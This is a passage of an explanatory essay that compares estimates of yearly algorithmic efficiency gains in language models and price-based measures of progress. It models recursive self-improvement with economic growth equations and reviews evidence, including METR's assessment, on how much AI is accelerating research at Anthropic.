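where k is the benefit of more computation and b is the quality of the methods and data. To find k, they used three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because the models in a family share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among models at the frontier of capability. The computation needed for a fixed capability therefore falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

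This figure is based on only 12 models, four in each family, and the estimate varies widely between families. LLaMA 2 alone gives 4x, while LLaMA 3.1 alone gives 20x. LLaMA 3.1 has the lowest k, which means that extra computation explains less of the rise in capability, so the formula attributes more of that rise to better methods. Including statistical uncertainty, the range is 1x to 50x. Ho and colleagues also estimated k from every model with a known training budget, which gave 2.7x. That is probably too low, because newer models tend to have both more computation and better methods, so some of the methods' contribution is attributed to computation.

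*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses a simpler method. For each score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of 10 benchmarks, it finds the models that reached that score with less training computation than any model before them, and fits a line through them. The training computation needed to reach a given score fell by a median of 16x a year across scores, and by a weighted average of about 60x.

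MIRI's estimate measures catch-up, the fall in the compute needed to match an existing model. Catch-up should be faster than progress at the frontier, because later developers know that the result is possible and can train their models to imitate a stronger model's output (distillation). Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models and MIRI included them, but this explains little of the difference, since Ho and colleagues' estimate was about 5x even with distilled models included. The method matters more. When Ho and colleagues tried an approach much like MIRI's, their median rose to about 10x, with individual results from 2x to 400x.

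Fitting lines to a handful of record-setting models is very sensitive to timing. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training computation. Extrapolated over a year, that is a 5¹²-fold improvement, or about 244 million. One of MIRI's scores gave about 30,000x for a similar reason, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched Grok 3, the first model to reach that score, about a week later with roughly a tenth of the computation. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a reader objected that two inefficient models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, were driving the results. Without them, the weighted average fell to 44x but the median stayed at 16x, so the median is more reliable than the 60x in the title.

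| Estimate | Period | What it measures | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2012–2023 | Pre-training FLOP for a given loss | about 3x |
| Ho and colleagues | 2023–2025 | Training FLOP for a given capability, frontier models | 6x (1x to 50x) |
| MIRI | 2023–2025 | Lowest training FLOP yet for a given score | 16x to 60x |

MIRI's overall judgement, which takes other evidence into account, was 20x, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x. Epoch AI's estimate, which also counts computation used after pre-training, was about 10x, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei guessed about 4x in 2025. The evidence doesn't support an estimate much more precise than "several times a year".

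Epoch AI also doubts that algorithms alone could account for its own figure of 10x a year. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, but the two designs do not look that different.

### Better data

Training on better text lets a model reach a given capability with fewer FLOP, even if the algorithm stays the same. Forecasters often call any improvement that computation does not explain "algorithmic progress". In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* (2025), Beren Millidge calls the label misleading because he thinks most of that improvement comes from data. But he sees signs that algorithms have begun to matter more, and points to reinforcement learning, new forms of attention and the Muon optimiser.

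Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by combining old and new model recipes, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, with old and new datasets, from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. OpenWebText contains about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. UltraFineWeb draws on a far larger part of the web, and its makers trained a classifier to select text that improves a model. Patel and Han write that a naive interpretation of their result would credit most of the progress from 2019 to 2024 to data engineering. That would give data a larger role than the 3x that Gundlach and colleagues allowed.

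Distillation also makes efficiency gains harder to measure. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT and needed only 3% of its training computation. This is a 33-fold gain for a developer who already has BERT. But DistilBERT learned from BERT, so a developer starting from nothing would have to train both, which takes 103% of the computation needed for BERT alone.

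### The choice of benchmark

An easy accuracy target makes algorithms look less important. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that even an old design can reach an easy target with a little extra computation. With a hard target, the old design might need an absurd amount of computation, so nearly all the improvement seems to come from algorithms. Hernandez and Brown measured their factor of 44 at AlexNet's accuracy, so a different target would have given a different factor.

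Developers may also train for the tests. Ho and colleagues checked for this by comparing benchmarks whose results AI companies publish with benchmarks they ignore. Models scored 0.12 capability units higher on the published ones, equal to about a fifth of a year's progress, but the difference was not statistically significant. This suggests that deliberate tuning is not a large part of the trend, though it does not rule out a broader drift towards skills that are easy to test.

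Older models can also be at a disadvantage because they were not trained for some of the tasks being measured. The index that MIRI used includes tasks in which a model operates software tools, and MIRI acknowledges that hardly anyone trained models to do this two years earlier. Part of the measured efficiency gain therefore comes from a change in what developers were trying to achieve.

Reasoning models add a further complication because they work through a problem at length before answering. This raises their scores without adding much to the training FLOP, but it makes them more expensive to run. MIRI compared two of Alibaba's Qwen models released about seven and a half months apart. The newer one needed about a tenth of the training computation and did better on the tests. It was also more expensive to use, because the price per token was about the same and it generated many more tokens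 for each answer.

### Algorithms that suit particular chips

A FLOP count can also mislead when an algorithm suits the chips badly. Suppose a new method halves C in the example but lowers U from 0.4 to 0.15. The run then takes 3.9 days instead of 2.9, so a developer with those chips would be right to reject the method even though it needs half the FLOP.

Mixture-of-experts models have some of this overhead. They save FLOP by skipping most of their parameters for each token, but sending tokens to the right experts and keeping the load even across chips takes time that FLOP counts don't include. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was probably larger in wall-clock time than in FLOP, because a Transformer can process all the tokens of a training text at once, which keeps a GPU much busier than reading them one after another, as an LSTM does.

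Developers also mostly scaled up methods that ran well on GPUs (an example of the hardware lottery), so estimates from published models provide little evidence about other methods.

### Price as a fourth measure

Wall-clock time, chip-hours and FLOP do not measure monetary cost. If a chip-hour costs $2, the example run costs about $1.39 million. A chip with twice the peak rate would halve the chip-hours, but if it costs $4 an hour, the total cost stays the same. Researchers who want to measure price usually study the price of using a finished model, because it is public, while training budgets are mostly secret.

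Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated what it cost to run three benchmarks on many models between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price any provider charged for them. Then they fitted

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

where logit(s) = ln(s/(1 − s)), which stretches out scores near 0% and 100%. The coefficient β₂ shows how fast the price of a fixed score changes. They included only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score.

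The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and by a factor of 11.7 a year on a set of competition mathematics problems. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, the factor was 4.7, but with only 13 data points the 90% interval ran from 0.7 to 32, so the price may not have fallen.

Prices can fall because models need fewer operations, because chips get cheaper or because sellers accept smaller profits. To remove the last cause, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which any company can download and offer, so that competition should already keep profits low. They then divided by the fall in hardware prices. Dividing the factor for all models by the factor for open-weight ones gives a rough figure for competition:

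| Benchmark | Total fall per year | Algorithms | Hardware | Competition and other causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3x | 3.2x | 1.4x | 1.2x |
| Competition mathematics | 11.7x | 3.3x | 1.4x | 2.5x |

The agreement between 3.2x and 3.3x is uncertain. The 90% interval for GPQA Diamond runs from 1.5x to 6.8x. When Gundlach and colleagues included all open-weight models instead of only the best value at each date, the GPQA figure fell to 0.85x, which would mean no algorithmic progress. The hardware correction is also debatable. They treat hardware costs as falling by 30% a year, so they divide by 1.43, but according to the title of the source they cite, performance per dollar improves by 30%. Dividing by 1.3 instead would raise 3.2x to 3.5x.

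The 3x a year in *Algorithmic progress in language models* does not confirm the price-based 3.2x, because it measures efficiency in training and the 3.2x measures efficiency in use. A developer can make a model cheaper to run by making it smaller and training it on more text, which may not reduce training FLOP. The price-based figure also includes gains from faster kernels, larger batches and lower precision, because dividing by the price of hardware does not remove them. This is an advantage for someone who wants to know how much more work a fixed set of chips can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls the efficiency of running models the ideal measure and gives the 3.2x half the weight in its combined estimate, with the other half split among three other measures.

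Price per token is a poor measure of price per result. MIRI found that the price per token at a given score fell by about 82x a year, while Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running a whole benchmark fell by 5x to 10x. Newer models often cost less per token but use many more tokens.

Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the record-holding model on a benchmark rose by 3x to 18x a year. If the price of a token falls tenfold but a slightly higher score takes a hundred times as many tokens, the record-setting run costs ten times as much. Among the best-value models on GPQA Diamond, the logit of the score rose by 1.30 a year, but by 0.68 with the price held fixed. About half of the measured progress on that benchmark was therefore associated with higher spending on each run.

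## How speed gains feed back into AI research

AI companies use their models to speed up the code that trains the next models. AlphaEvolve's kernels are one example, and Anthropic's training-code test imitates this kind of work. If each new model is also better at finding speedups, the gains could build on one another. That depends on how much each gain helps produce the next, which timing a single program can't measure.

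### Walsh's fast-thinking dog

*The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) gives six arguments against the idea that machine intelligence will show runaway growth once machines can improve themselves. Walsh disputed only the runaway growth, and expected machines to surpass people within 30 or 40 years. The first argument is that speed is not intelligence. Computers run much faster than brains, but a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess.

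Yampolskiy (2015) drew a similar distinction a year earlier in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*. Extra memory or a faster processor makes almost any system perform better, but the system needs new algorithms to get better at improving itself. Buying more memory only scales a system up, whereas a system that designs a faster kind of memory has become better at self-improvement.

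In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) rejected the argument that speeding up a dog's thinking would not enable it to play chess. He argued that an Intel 286, a processor from the 1980s, is too slow to recognise live speech, but a much faster version could do it. He also suggested that a dog might learn decent chess after thousands of years of training, but conceded that this is speculation until someone can simulate a dog.

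The 286 would eventually get the right answer, so speed determines whether the answer arrives in time to be useful. The dog has no chance of success on any attempt, so even a thousand times as many attempts would not help. GPT-6 Astra was like the dog on the six desktop tasks it never fully completed, and running it ten times as fast would probably have produced the same failures sooner.

Walsh is therefore right that speed adds no abilities directly, but it may add them indirectly through AI research. A program that finds a useful change to an AI system once in a thousand attempts will find ten times as many in the same time if it runs ten times as fast, and some of those changes may give the next system new abilities. A dog that thought faster would not gain abilities this way, because dogs do not design other dogs. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists another reply, Sotala's argument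 that an AI could form more powerful mental representations than people do. That reply is about the quality of thought, so it does not refute Walsh's point about speed.

Yampolskiy's distinction between hardware and algorithms is less reliable. A better attention kernel is new software, but it only raises utilisation, so it acts like a limited supply of extra chips. Yampolskiy's example of an optimising compiler applied to itself also involves only software. The first pass might make the compiler 20% faster, the second 3%, and later ones nothing, since a faster compiler still applies the same optimisations. Extra chips, however, can lead to better algorithms if researchers use them for experiments.

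### Adding up a series of gains

Suppose the first gain is 10% and each gain makes possible another that is r times as large. The gains are then 10%, 10% × r, 10% × r² and so on, and for r below 1 they add up to

10% / (1 − r)

| r | Sum of the gains | Final speed if the gains compound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 1.21x |
| 0.9 | 100% | 2.65x |
| 1 or more | no limit | no limit |

An endless series of improvements can have a modest total. Walsh gave the example of a system whose improvements are each half the size of the last, so its intelligence never more than doubles. Yampolskiy answered that diminishing gains can also add up without limit, as in the harmonic series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on. This is true, but the series grows slowly. If the gains were 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on, always measured against the original speed, doubling the speed would take more than 12,000 of them.

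In *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency*, Wang (2018) simulated a process in which programs write other programs. Each program generates a successor at random from its own set of probabilities, and the process keeps the successor only if it has fewer expected further steps to the best program. With up to about a million programs, the number of steps needed grew only logarithmically with the number of programs.

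However, calculating the scores took longer than trying every program would have. As with Hutter's algorithm, the impressive speed leaves out a large amount of computing time. The simulation finds a better improver quickly only because the scores already identify which programs are good at improving.

The series also leaves out time. Even with r equal to 1, progress slows if each gain takes twice as long to find as the one before.

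### The growth equation

Economists have a standard way to bring time in. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a 1995 model of innovation by Charles Jones:

Ȧ = L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training computation needed for a given capability. Ȧ is the rate at which A rises, and L is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ describes how much adding researchers at any one moment speeds up progress. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make only twice as much progress, perhaps because they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how much harder new ideas become to find as A rises.

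One estimate is that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5x a year. The fall in training time equals the fall in computation only if the hardware and its utilisation stayed the same.

With λ and β both equal to 1, the equation reduces to Ȧ = L, so a fixed group of researchers adds the same amount to A every year. If A goes from 1 to 2, 3, 4 and 5, its growth rate is 100%, then 50%, 33% and 25%, which are the terms of Yampolskiy's harmonic series. A keeps growing, but maintaining a constant growth rate would require ever more researchers.

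An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%. In the Jones equation, the elasticity of Ȧ with respect to A is 1 − β. Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as a growth rate of A that increases as A rises, with outside inputs such as human labour held fixed. This requires an elasticity above 1. At 1, growth is exponential, and below 1 the growth rate gradually falls toward zero.

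Walsh used two functions to distinguish exponential growth from a true mathematical singularity. The first, 2^t, has an elasticity of 1. The second, 1/(1 − t), has an elasticity of 2 and reaches infinity at t = 1. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for the second kind of growth, in which capabilities become infinite in finite time. In practice elasticities change, so an acceleration may turn out to be temporary.

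The measured elasticity is well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors. Studies of software and AI found the same when they excluded help from AI itself.

### Loops that run through AI

The next version of the model lets AI do some of the research. Algorithmic efficiency and training compute together determine C, the capability of the AI, and C then helps to raise A. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration becomes

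(elasticity of Ȧ to A) + (elasticity of Ȧ to C) × (elasticity of C to A) > 1

The second part is the core feedback loop. Its two elasticities multiply because an improvement has to pass through both steps, so the loop is weak if either step is weak. Even a large gain in model capability adds little to the loop if research depends mainly on something else.

Cunningham and colleagues add possible bottlenecks in human labour, data, and the chips used to train models, run experiments and run AI researchers. These bottlenecks do not change the condition, but a shortage of any of these inputs could lower the elasticities over time.

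AI may also be better at improving some algorithms than others. Suppose a training run has two necessary processes whose costs add up, so that

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If two parts each account for half of the computation and AI can improve only the second, overall efficiency (A) can at most double, however much the second part's efficiency (A₂) improves. This is Amdahl's law applied to computation instead of time. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as in making models cheaper to run, and less with new architectures.

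For the same reason, they separate narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. Only the narrow ones are part of the core feedback loop. Progress in algorithmic efficiency could therefore accelerate for a while with little effect outside AI research, mathematics and other fields where answers are easy to verify.

In another feedback loop, more capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for chips and data that further improve AI's capabilities. This loop could in principle sustain an acceleration without any improvement in algorithms. The calibration below omits it, partly because it would work more slowly.

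The last addition concerns the cost of running AI researchers. If better algorithms make a model twice as cheap to run, a company can run twice as many copies on the same chips, and those copies can look for further savings. The evidence so far suggests that this loop is weak. In an experiment that METR published in July 2026, agents tried to speed up NanoGPT training. Human contributors' labour cost roughly $2,500 per 1% speedup, by their own account. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress flattened out after a few thousand dollars per run. (The agents' curve comes from a single run.)

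### How strong the loops are now

To put numbers on the condition, Cunningham and colleagues rewrite it as a product of three terms:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithmic efficiency on capability > 1

They measure the first term by comparing the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of research effort. They take both to be about 3x a year, which gives ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. For the third term they use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which grew out of the combined benchmark score in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Across models, ECI rises by about 6.5 points for each unit of ln(compute), or 4.5 points per doubling. They assume that a gain in efficiency has the same effect as an equal gain in compute.

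The second term is the least certain. For the product to exceed 1, each additional ECI point must raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research more than about 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure at 9%. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not established that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported a 4x gain in their own productivity, which works out to ln 4 / 16, or about 0.09 per point. Multiplying the unrounded value by 6.5 gives a loop strength of 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loops are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration but seem to be getting stronger.

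This conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. The 4x figure is self-reported, and they consider it very likely too high. A true gain of 2x would mean only 4% per point. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and if the 4x gain had come entirely from the last eight points, the recent figure would be 17%. The rate of algorithmic progress matters as much. If that rate is 10x a year, as Epoch AI estimates, rather than 3x, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7%, below the 9% estimate.

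Research effort may also have grown faster than 3x a year recently, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

A second way to estimate the missing term uses spending. If companies spend their research budgets efficiently, the effect of capability on research effort equals the share of the budget spent on running AI researchers, multiplied by a factor that reflects how well a better model substitutes for more copies. Cunningham and colleagues put that factor at 0.15 to 0.3 on the ECI scale. For the effect to reach 0.15, a company would have to spend at least half of its research budget on running AI. No company publishes this share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is probably still low, so this estimate also suggests that the loop is below the threshold.

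### Three one-off doublings

The model shows how chips, researchers and algorithms differ. The exponents below are invented, but they give a loop strength of 0.5, close to the estimate above. Let λ and β be 1, with research effort in place of labour, so that the growth rate of A is research effort divided by A, and let

research effort = L^0.4 × E^0.4 × K^0.2 × (A × T)^0.5

L is human work, E is chips for experiments, K is chips for running AI researchers, and T is chips for training. Doubling chips doubles E, K and T. Doubling the speed of human and AI researchers has the same effect as doubling L and K.

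| One-off doubling | Effective training compute at once (A × T) | Growth rate of A at once | A in the long run, compared with no doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 2x | 2.1x | 4.6x |
| Researcher speed | 1x | 1.5x | 2.3x |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 2x | 0.7x | 1x |

Doubling the number of chips helps most because it raises both capability and research effort without using up the easy ideas. Faster researchers find the next improvements sooner but do not improve the current model. Doubling algorithmic efficiency raises capability immediately, but efficiency then grows more slowly than before because the remaining ideas are harder to find and the better AI makes up for only part of the difficulty, so the head start fades over the following years.

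The last row directly tests for self-sustaining acceleration, and its 0.7x means that doubling A lowers A's growth rate. If the exponent on A × T were 1.2 instead of 0.5, doubling A would raise its growth rate by 15%, and growth would keep accelerating. Yampolskiy's view that better algorithms improve the ability to improve therefore holds in this model only when the exponent is above 1. Below 1, extra chips do more for future progress than a one-off algorithmic gain of the same size.

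A loop below the threshold still speeds up progress. If growth in people and chips alone would raise A by 1%, a loop strength of 0.5 adds another 0.5%, then 0.25% and so on, for a total of 2%. Progress could therefore be twice as fast as without the loop, but it would still depend on continued growth in people and chips.

### Experiments need chips and time

AI researchers can propose ideas quickly, but testing them usually requires training models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its 2024 research compute for experiments and 10% for final training runs. It is unclear to what extent additional thinking can make up for a lack of chips.

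Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. A common formula, with equal weight on researchers' work W and experimental compute E, is

R = (½W^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Suppose W and E both start at 1, and AI raises W a hundredfold with no extra chips. If σ is 2, work and chips are substitutes, and research output rises from 1 to about 30. If σ is 0.5, they are complements, and output rises only to 1.98. Even unlimited work could not raise it beyond 2 in that case.

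Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They found that compute and labour are substitutes in their baseline version, but complements in a version that accounts for the growing size of the most advanced models. Model size matters because a useful experiment may have to be a certain fraction of the size of a real training run. If so, a company whose compute and largest training runs both grow tenfold can run no more experiments than before. Because the two versions disagree and the data cover only four companies, the study doesn't settle whether compute and labour are substitutes or complements.

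*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) similarly argues, from limited data, that software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments needed proportionally more compute as the largest runs grew. It is unclear whether they do. Small experiments need little compute, but the evidence on scale-dependent gains suggests that they may reveal little about what works at large scale. If returns stayed at the estimated levels after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about 1.5 years.

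Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem of scale with an extreme case:

C = min(A, T) × T

If training compute T stays at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 changes nothing, because the better algorithms need more chips to have any effect. One reply is that companies may have found mostly large-scale methods because their budgets kept growing. A company with a fixed supply of chips would have reason to look for methods that work in small runs, as university researchers already do to some extent. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it on a company that stopped adding chips.

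AI could also save compute by choosing better experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite a test at Anthropic in which Mythos Preview made a better research decision than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

Some research takes time however many chips are available. Suppose a project takes 20 days, of which people spend 12 on planning and coding and 8 waiting for training runs to finish. If AI does the planning and coding ten times as fast, the project takes 9.2 days, a speedup of 2.2x. Even if planning and coding took no time, the speedup would be only 2.5x. Extra chips would allow more projects to run side by side, but they would shorten each training run only as far as its work can be divided among them. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* notes that there is no direct evidence on how much such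 slow processes hold back progress.

Tasks that only people can do set a similar limit. In the model of *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, better technology lets each chip do more of the tasks that AI already handles and reduces the share of tasks that AI cannot do. Because the tasks are complements, those left to people eventually limit the gains from efficiency alone. Much as with Walsh's dog, speed on familiar tasks cannot replace the missing ones. The model leaves out limits on training and experimental compute, so it does not resolve the problem that Whitfill and Wu studied.

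### Measured acceleration at Anthropic

Anthropic watches for a sustained doubling of its rate of progress due to AI. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher.

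The September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 did not report a sustained doubling either. Its estimate, as reported by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was a speedup of at least 1.5x, which does not rule out 2x.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed on 5 November, after researchers had spent about 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), their main conclusion was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast (plausible range 1.3x to 3x) as between March 2024 and October 2025.

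The main public evidence of acceleration is Anthropic's version of the ECI. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of it to AI but considers that share very uncertain.

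These figures are close to Anthropic's test but don't show whether it has been met. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.8x. The same calculation gives 1.2x and 2.6x at the ends of METR's range. According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the report and Anthropic's safety policy that the company had already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day, agrees that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low. It also describes it as plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

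The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may overstate progress on other work. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.

Self-sustaining acceleration is defined with outside inputs held fixed, so a measured doubling of the pace is not in itself evidence of it. Even if training compute did not grow faster, the supply of chips used to run experiments and AI researchers might have. The doubling also fits a loop strength of about 0.5, which can double the pace but is too weak to sustain acceleration. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but its researchers changed their minds about this several times and have little confidence in the finding.

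### What self-reporting leaves unchecked

In informal polls in October, Anthropic employees with access to its best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. Infobae reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because employees gave them with little effort and one person's productivity is not the company's pace. The 12x estimate can be consistent with a company pace 1.9 times as fast, since by Amdahl's law a 12x speedup on about 52% of the work produces that overall gain. But a much smaller speedup on more of the work could produce the same pace, so it does not confirm the employees' estimates.

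METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey, in a review of the company's February risk report. METR found that the survey provided little evidence because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and because people are poor at judging how much AI speeds them up.

The benchmark index does not rely on opinion, but its result depends on which models Anthropic includes. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave an acceleration of 1.7x, and METR's figure is higher because it adds newer models that Anthropic has not released. Thezvi notes that one could argue from the public models alone that there was a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change in pace. Outsiders cannot run the unreleased models, so they cannot check the data points behind the higher figure.

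Outside readers cannot see most of the other evidence either, because Anthropic used its right to redact non-public information from the assessment to remove most of what METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining what drives the speedup could help others go faster. He also wrote that AI is speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much", and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

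METR, which had independent access, concluded that the public August report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. AI companies give METR access to their models but do not pay it. Its assessment covers only Anthropic, so comparable figures for other companies are missing.

The 80% estimate requires knowing what the company would have achieved without AI, which neither surveys nor benchmark trends show. Cunningham and colleagues suggest an experiment in which a company gives its teams random amounts of labour and experimental compute and compares their progress. They propose using AI labour because human researchers would be expensive. They also ask companies to publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI, which would replace several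 guesses in their calibration.
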